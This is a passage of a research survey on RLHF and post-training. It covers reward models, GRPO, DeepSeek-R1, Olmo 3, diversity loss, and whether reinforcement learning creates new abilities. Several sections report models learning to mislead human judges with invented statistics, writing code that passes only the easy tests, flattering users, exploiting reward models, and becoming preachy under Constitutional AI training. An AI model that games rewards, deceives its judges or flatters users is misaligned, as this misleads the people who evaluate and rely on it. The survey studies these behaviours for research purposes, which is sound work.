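| Questions, reward model from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were correct barely more often than before. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests the judges wrote but failed harder tests.

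A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code, which cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable and didn't show the reward models the stories at all. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right. The critics repeated one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer base model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept their other changes, the model learned little.

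The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they agree that the risk is real. But their result suggests that the original figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead. Wen and colleagues had also found that training for actual correctness misled people far less. Both results suggest that the judge, whether a person or a model, should have enough information to recognise a right answer.

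The programming experiment also shows a risk of checkable rewards. Its training reward consisted of two easy tests, with no human opinion involved, and the model learned to pass easy tests.

### Less variety

Even a reward that ranks answers correctly can make a model repetitive. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) had models summarise each of 500 Reddit posts 16 times. After RLHF, the summaries of a single post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model writes in a similar style whatever the post.

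RLHF models, however, handled unfamiliar multi-step instructions better than SFT models did. The researchers saw no clear difference in variety between the two on instruction following, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. A stronger KL penalty, intended to keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model, lowered both quality and variety.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models also resemble each other. They asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. A model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

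Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that unrelated answers are too weak a baseline, because two answers to the same question share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers to the same question with different ideas, 20% to 32% had similarity scores above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that score two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. In the new study, 80.5% of the answers about time still mentioned a river, though many other images appeared occasionally. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users can partly remedy the problem with little effort.

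Neither of these two studies shows how much RLHF contributed, since they compared finished models.

### Judges that follow written principles

Developers first reduced their dependence on human raters by using other models as judges. In December 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method meant to make a model less harmful without human labels for harm. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning. Next, a model compared pairs of new answers using the principles, and Anthropic used its choices to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

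This training, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, makes comparisons cheap to collect and puts the standard in writing, where anyone can read and revise it. But the reward is still a learned score, and Anthropic found that too much training made its models preachy or led them to add the same comforting phrases to most answers to harmful requests. The AI judge may also have been trained on human preferences.

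### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Training can avoid the learned score by checking outputs against a known answer or a unit test. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning for this skill but didn't publish the details of the training. It reported that results improved with more training and more time to reason. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

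The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It had first run an experiment, R1-Zero, that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. A program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because it expected the model being trained to exploit one over a long training run.

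The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times, then compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer counts as $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx 1.7$ and each wrong one as about $-0.6$. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

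R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from about 16% to 78%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps to make a usable product. The version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 gives scores after each step. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

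| Step | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| 3 | SFT on about 600,000 selected reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing and factual questions | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards for reasoning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 87.6% |

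The model had most of its mathematical skill before DeepSeek added a preference reward in the last training stage. During that stage, its AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points and its mathematics score by less than 2. DeepSeek used the preference reward for only the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates because longer use led the model to exploit it.

DeepSeek describes the helpfulness reward as a way to capture human preferences, but the reward is based on 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. A language model also judges AlpacaEval, so some of the 25 points may reflect how language models rate answers rather than what people prefer.

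Whether or not checkable rewards create new abilities, they appealed to developers because a program can grade millions of answers without human raters' fatigue or their bias toward answers that sound good.

### Rubrics and simulated workplaces

Many useful answers have no single correct result to check, so a rubric divides the judgment of an answer into smaller ones. An answer to a question about chest pain might gain points for advising the user to call an ambulance and lose points for guessing at a diagnosis. A language model checks each item, and the total becomes the reward.

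Moonshot, another Chinese company, combined checkable rewards with rubrics for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. On open-ended requests, the model compared its own answers using written criteria. To discourage flattery, one rule forbade opening with a compliment to the user or the question. Moonshot acknowledged that its rules could favour answers that sounded confident even when the question was ambiguous. A rubric can make over-optimisation easier to notice because people can read it and look for loopholes, though they may miss some.

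Developers also began to train models on longer tasks in simulated workplaces, such as a customer-service desk with a database and a set of company rules. The model looks up an order, talks to a simulated customer and issues a refund. A program can check whether the database shows the right refund and whether anything else has changed. Rubrics can cover what the database doesn't record, such as whether the model explained a delay.

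### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The leading American companies don't publish their full recipes, so the best view of a modern pipeline comes from open models. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in late 2025, and *Olmo 3* (2025) documents its data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. The family includes Think, which reasons at length, and Instruct, which answers directly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe the versions with 7 billion parameters:

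| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 2.3 million reasoning examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Starts from Think's SFT model, then adds about 2.2 million examples, including tool use and answers from GPT models |
| DPO | About 200,000 pairs | About 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts, with no KL penalty | Same method |

SFT contributes most of the reliability on easier problems. On GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, the base model got 56% right on one attempt. Think got 92% after SFT and 93% at the end of training. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Instruct starts from Think's SFT model because the reasoning examples also improved Instruct's mathematics and programming without making its answers longer.

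The DPO stage replaces the human comparisons used in InstructGPT with pairs made by models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the Instruct pairs were labeled by a simple rule that ranked a stronger model's answer above a weaker one's. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. Human preferences still influence the data indirectly, because OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 partly on human feedback.

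The developers then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They removed those the model already solved too often, since these would have taught it little.

Because every stage is public, researchers can also see where unwanted habits come from. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning across 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's:

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
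| Change during SFT | −62 | −38 |
| Change during DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Change during reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

So preference training isn't the main cause of sameness here. The Think model lost most of its variety by imitating two other models, while versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of theirs on average. Some of the loss is welcome, since wrong answers vary more than right ones, but correct answers became more alike too. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't restore variety without changing the training. However, they tried switching off the model's reasoning, not asking for variety in the prompt, which had worked for Schaeffer and colleagues.

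Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced flattery in the same way through Olmo 3 and two other open models. These are the results for Olmo 3 Instruct or its counterpart at each stage, with higher scores meaning more flattery:

| Behaviour | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
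| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters the user in personal matters | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three models and three tests, the preference stage increased flattery in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the flattery was already present by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Checkable rewards do not eliminate it either, since Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by almost 12 points during the last stage, which used those rewards.

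*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a different result for the same model family. On its measure, sycophantic agreement more than doubled during Olmo 3's DPO stage, and the preference pairs based on the strength of the models increased it more than those judged by GPT-4.1. The two papers measure different behaviours, so both may be right.

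Neither study rules out human feedback as a cause of flattery. The preference stages they studied used DPO or a similar method, and Olmo 3's preference pairs came from models rather than human raters. Much of Olmo 3's SFT data came from chatbots that had already learned from human feedback, so a model could learn their flattery by imitation. Yang and colleagues recommend removing flattery from the training data at every stage, which seems sensible whichever account is right.

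### Where people's judgment still counts

Checkable rewards do little for open-ended writing. When a version of Olmo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, a language model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions won over 97% of such comparisons, though their stories were more formulaic. Similarly, OpenAI found in 2024 that human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

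Judging tone is also hard to automate, because a program can count compliments, but whether a reply is kind or merely ingratiating depends on the user's situation. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that the company's measurements had not detected.

A program can only partly check whether a response follows the user's intent. If a tenant asks for a firm letter, a program can verify that the letter has three paragraphs and mentions the deposit, but it can't detect that the tenant also hopes to stay on good terms with the landlord.

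With rubrics, people decide what a good answer contains instead of marking each answer themselves. For example, 262 doctors helped write more than 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025. Such criteria can be reused for many rounds of marking, but people still have to choose them, weight them, and revise them when a model meets them without giving good answers.

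People also disagree about which answers are good, and a single score hides this. Jiang and colleagues collected judgments from 25 people on each example. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

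## 2025 to 2026: whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones

Many researchers took gains like R1-Zero's in mathematics to mean that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches models new ways to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models without this training more attempts.

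### The base models catch up

For mathematics, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions of the same models trained on checkable rewards. They used six sets of problems, from school arithmetic to competition questions. They also tested programming and questions about images, where the starting models had already gone through some post-training. For each problem they sampled up to 1,024 answers and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

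With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored clearly higher than the base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The team also trained Qwen2.5 7B itself, on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

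| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, new problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the base and trained models perform almost equally at 256 attempts, and on MATH500 the trained model is one point ahead. The base model has a notable lead only on Omni-MATH, after longer training. These runs provide no evidence that training expands what a model can solve, nor do they establish that it always reduces it.

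The overlap between the solved problems supports the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a range of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting version had solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues also checked two AIME questions and found that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was already most likely to give. These results fit reweighting, in which training makes rare successes common.

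The training method suggests why. A group of attempts that all fail gives the algorithm no signal. The base model failed about a third of its training problems even with 256 attempts at each, and training used only eight attempts at a time, so the problems it could have learned most from hardly ever produced a reward. Training also favours whichever approach succeeds most often, so the model may become unable to solve problems that need an unusual approach.

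When k is large, a model has many attempts at each question and could reach the correct answer by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-arithmetic questions that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the hardest AIME questions, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out an unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing evidently doesn't explain why the base model catches up at large k, although six AIME questions are a very small sample.

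It can be hard to tell a solution from a lucky guess, though. One of the two base-model answers that the paper prints as correct is to a problem about 900 residents and the things they own. The model sets up the right equation, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It also calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the model reaches the correct answer, 73.

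Training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand what it could solve, adding solutions that reinforcement learning had not found. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by R1, and this version beat the base model at every k tested.

Reinforcement learning also had not brought out all of the base model's existing abilities. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 on new Omni-MATH problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. In principle, a developer could gain much more from elicitation alone.

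### What pretraining leaves to amplify

Outsiders can't check what data Qwen or Llama was pretrained on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language.

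Reinforcement learning on school mathematics quickly pushed each network towards a single format. One small network at first wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM. Within one pass through the training questions, it had switched mostly to the TinyGSM style, which gave more correct answers. A network pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 settled on that style instead, although its TinyGSM answers were initially more accurate, and its final accuracy was lower than the first network's.

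The outcome also depended on model size. After pretraining on all three datasets, the small model ended up producing code in TinyGSM's style, while the large one produced ordinary language. The same reward can therefore amplify different behaviors, and not always the best one available.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning depends on what pretraining supplies. It is weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because a new line of reasoning is harder to trace than a format. Zhao and colleagues also found that training on the easy questions improved results on harder ones, so the training did more than select a format.

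### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that the pessimistic results came from testing problems the base models could already solve. This explanation fits MATH500, where the base model solves 96% of the problems within 256 attempts and has almost nothing left to learn. It is less convincing for Omni-MATH, where 31% of the new problems remained unsolved.

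The researchers designed a task that no model could have seen before, using 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by deleting a letter that repeats the one before it. Each function has a meaningless name, such as func_16. They gave the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B the definitions and had it work through examples. They then removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, to train it to apply each function from its name alone.

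In the next stage, the model was given only the functions' names and received a reward if its final string was right. The researchers split the functions into two groups and trained the model on pairs from one group. When tested on the other group, it solved 64% of the pairs. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30% on problems with three nested functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although it had never trained on more than two. When reinforcement learning used single functions instead, accuracy on three or more stayed near zero.

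The starting model didn't catch up on the hard problems when given more attempts. With five nested functions, a model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the trained model's lead shrank with more attempts, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Averaging the results for easy and hard problems could hide this difference between them.

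The model's mistakes changed too. Before this training, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors came from carrying out a single function incorrectly.

Some of the skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of them, it solved 35% without further practice at Countdown. A model trained on the strings but not on the basics of Countdown failed completely.

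It is unclear how new this skill is, because Llama's training data surely included a lot of code with nested functions. The model may have learned to apply a familiar pattern to functions identified only by name. The researchers note that artificial tasks like theirs may not capture the messiness of real reasoning.

### A network with a known past

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the same objection to the Llama experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. To avoid the problem, they pretrained a small network from scratch on strings of symbols and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for reducing a long string to the right single symbol.

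Answers could be no longer than 256 tokens, which is too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so the network had to find shortcuts. For instance, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can turn "bae" straight into "a".

At the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every step against the rules, and saw that the network first got better at applying single rules and only later relied on valid shortcuts, many of which it reused across problems. The shortcuts appeared reliably only if pretraining had included long runs of consecutive reductions, and the same number of reductions scattered through the data was not enough.

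A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. The test included 40 circuits at each of four levels that exceeded the length limit. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also applied one kind of shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, though training had never required it.

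This is the clearest case of reinforcement learning creating a capability. However, these problems are hard because of the length limit, and the starting model might have solved many of them step by step with a higher limit. Training created a shorter procedure, which is still valuable to anyone who pays per token.

### Longer training and search agents

Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. In the Omni-MATH runs above, however, pass@256 fell as training continued. More training can't be enough by itself, and the choice of problems presumably matters a great deal.

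In *KARL* (2026), researchers at the software company Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to search large collections of documents. One version learned to search a collection of almost 27 million entries and write reports on biomedical questions. Its score, which reflects how many of the expected facts a report contains, rose from 66 to 85 out of 100. On average, the better of two reports by the trained model outscored the best of sixteen by the original.

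That is a large practical gain, but the comparison stops at sixteen attempts, and in mathematics base models often needed dozens or hundreds to catch up. The test also had only 65 questions, and it measured report quality, not whether previously unsolvable problems became solvable.

Another KARL experiment used questions with a single right answer. The trained model solved 37% of the questions that the original model had failed in all sixteen attempts, counting a question as solved if at least one of another sixteen attempts succeeded. The researchers had left these questions out of training, so the model hadn't memorised their answers. But the original model would have solved some of that 37% if it had been given another sixteen attempts without any training. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of failing all sixteen times and a 28% chance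 of succeeding at least once in the next sixteen.

### When the parts are not enough

Other attempts to teach models to combine skills had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to an accuracy above 69%, and found that they mostly failed on problems that required combining two skills. One explanation, from Yuan and colleagues, is that such training does not reward combining skills.

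That account is incomplete. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts did not improve a model that could do each part but had seen no combined examples. The same training worked well once SFT had included two-part examples. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found much the same on chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Brief SFT on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With an easier set of functions, the corresponding figures were 48% and 61%.

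*Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difficulty of the training problems may explain it. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could probably solve occasionally, giving it some successes to learn from.

Even successful training generalises unevenly. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and expressions of unfamiliar shapes, but remained weak when most of the calculation was nested on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)). *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends that developers favour whole tasks over drills in individual skills, because practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while drills may not teach a model to combine them.

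### One problem in three regimes

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that we cannot say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without first specifying what the starting model can do. The relevant measurements are whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each component skill when told which one to use.

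For example, in one problem from Qu's experiments, operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F, G and F again to 48213 gives 82134, then 12134, then 21341. A program checks every intermediate string, so the model gets no reward for reaching the right final answer by luck.

If the model has learned F but not G, it can get to 82134 but no further. Every attempt fails, so reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. Qu calls this regime acquisition-limited, and the remedy is to teach G some other way, for instance with demonstrations.

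Now suppose the model has learned both operations, but only separately. It can turn 48213 into 82134, and it can turn 82134 into 12134 when given that string, but it does not complete the sequence by itself. In this composition-limited regime, reinforcement learning can help if the model occasionally produces a complete solution during training. Otherwise, the model needs worked examples that combine the operations, easier problems, or rewards for intermediate steps.

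Finally, a model may already complete the sequence on some attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes it do so more often, which Qu calls amplification.

Qu created these situations in three small models by varying their supervised training, then gave all of them the same reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems with two to four operations:

| Supervised training | F alone / G alone | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
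|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 100% / 100% | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| The same, plus 300 combinations | 100% / 100% | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the third row, the model solved 18% of the problems with 64 attempts at each before reinforcement learning, and 45% with a single attempt afterwards. Making the solutions it could already produce for each problem more likely can't easily account for that gain, so practice on the problems it could solve must have helped it solve others.

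Gemma-3-1B, taught F and G separately, also solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, but the training raised its pass@1 to 48%, averaged over three runs. Qu later found in the logs that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for learning to start. A model that scores zero on a test may therefore still solve enough training problems for reinforcement learning to work.

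Measuring component skills predicted the results less well. Some models that had been trained on G only within 300 combined examples scored 0% or 1% on G alone, but they solved a few complete problems, and reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. They could evidently use G in context but not in isolation. Qu concedes that measuring the components hasn't yet been shown to improve predictions. In these experiments, the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the model sometimes succeeded during training. Measuring the components may be more useful for deciding what to teach next.

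The framework makes the earlier results look less contradictory. Most of the mathematics in the study by Yue and colleagues falls under amplification, while Yuan and colleagues studied composition in cases where the model could earn rewards. But all of Qu's models are small, and the operations are trivial. Real mathematics has no agreed list of components, so two people might divide the same proof differently.

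### Search, tools and new information

Li and Liu, who report no experiments, argue that new abilities come from search, tools or outside information, not from reinforcement learning itself. They say even a sudden improvement may only be a reweighting of answers the model could already give, because a modest change in the reward can make a rare answer the usual one. If an answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.2, then in the ideal solution a reward advantage of 1 raises its probability to 13%, and an advantage of 2 raises it to 96%.

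Li and Liu also warn against comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on poor examples. According to Qu, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT tended to memorise its training examples in controlled tasks, while reinforcement learning generalised better to new cases. Li and Liu would ask where the examples came from. They think it is fairer to compare reinforcement learning with SFT on answers that a checker has selected from the model's own attempts or from a search.

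Two of the studies above made such a comparison, using SFT on the model's own correct answers, and reinforcement learning did better in both. In Yuan and colleagues' string task, SFT reached 15% on pairs of functions, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions. Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewriting task suggests a reason. A correct answer may contain a harmless but invalid step, which SFT trains the model to copy. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in them than in successful ones.

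These results count against the strongest version of Li and Liu's view, since neither task involved tools, an explicit search or rewards for intermediate steps. Training did, however, include problems easy enough for the model to solve. Solving those changed what the model tried next, which helped it solve harder ones. Each step may be elicitation, but the trained model solves problems that its starting version failed in a thousand attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning can create capabilities, provided that the model can already solve easier problems that lead towards them.

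### What carries over to human preferences

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. KARL's reports come closest to the open-ended writing that RLHF is meant to improve, but their scores still depend on a list of expected facts.

One advantage of human preferences over a pass-or-fail check is that people can say which attempt came closest even when every attempt fails, as they did for the simulated robot that learned to backflip. In principle, RLHF could therefore lead a model towards a combination of skills that a check on the final result would never reward. This requires judges who can recognise partial progress. The reward model must also stay accurate as the answers change, which over-optimisation makes difficult.

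It is unclear how much the KL penalty restricts this. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty preserved some variety in format and kept pass@64 stable. Yue and colleagues found that adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Most of what RLHF teaches may not require new abilities. Li and Liu place many forms of instruction following, formatting and style among behaviours that the base model already produces readily, and the persona selection model likewise treats the Assistant as a character learned in pretraining. Harder requests may be composition-limited, meaning that they require the model to combine abilities it already has. InstructGPT's mostly English reply to a Swedish request is a possible example. The model could follow the request and had learned at least some Swedish, but its training had provided little incentive to combine the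 two.

Anthropic's early programming tests are one direct test of a preference reward. In them, putting a couple of examples in the prompt improved the starting model slightly more than RLHF did. An equivalent test for role-play would need to give the base model a good prompt and hundreds of attempts at each scene, and judges would need to read every attempt.

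## 2022 to 2026: how gains from post-training compare with gains from scale

A company that wants a better model can pretrain a larger one or improve the one it has. Comparing the two options requires a common unit. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used model size as a rough unit, reporting that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. In December 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues defined a more general unit in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a survey of ways to improve models after pretraining.

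### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to improve a benchmark score as much as the technique does. For example, if a technique raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and reaching 60% without it would take five times the pretraining compute, the gain is 5.

How post-training compares with scale depends heavily on the test. Judged by labellers' preferences, post-training improved the small InstructGPT model as much as a more than 100-fold increase in scale would have. On benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt, it brought roughly no improvement or made the model worse.

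Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of technique, most of which can work without any further training of the model:

| Kind | What it involves | Further training of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Changing the text the model receives | No |
| Scaffolding | Programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it | Usually not |
| Solution choice | Generating several answers and picking one | Usually not |
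| Tool use | Teaching the model to use a new tool | Often |
| Data | Producing more or better examples for fine-tuning | Yes |

Epoch AI puts the typical gain at a factor of 5 to 20 in its summary and 5 to 30 in its detailed results. These figures come from benchmarks relevant to each technique, so they are a poor measure of how much a model improves overall. Two techniques that each give a fivefold gain may also give less than a 25-fold gain together, because they may correct the same mistakes.

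The one-time cost was always less than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and often less than 0.1%. Most of the techniques did not make the model more expensive to run, but a few raised the cost of each answer by up to about 100 times. That can cancel the saving. Take a method that samples 100 answers and keeps the best, and suppose it is worth ten times the pretraining compute. Efficient pretraining usually enlarges the model and its training text in equal proportion, so ten times the compute gives a model about 3.2 times as large, which costs about 3.2 times as much to run. If $P$ is the cost of pretraining the original model and $Q$ is what it would cost to run over its lifetime, the two options add

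$$9P + 2.2\,Q \quad\text{(larger model)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 99\,Q \quad\text{(sampling)}$$

Sampling takes less compute only while $Q$ is below about 9% of $P$. A company with millions of users would soon reach that threshold, though a research group might never do so.

### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how good the underlying base model is, which the leading companies rarely reveal. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with a curve for Claude. They were discussing whether companies should agree on limits to a model's loss, and hold to each limit until they can understand and monitor AI systems better.

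Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. This view is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, though harnessing that intelligence could still be difficult and valuable under it.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that number. A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two and a half equally likely tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss is so low because code is more predictable than most prose. Anthropic used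 different data, so one can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

The loss depends only on the base model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful assistants. The loss also doesn't improve when a model reasons before answering. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, they therefore probably differ in their training after pretraining or in how long they reason.

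### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan measured ability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index uses the same kind of formula as a reward model. It treats a model's chance of success on a benchmark as a logistic function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both from the scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the public scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

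Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
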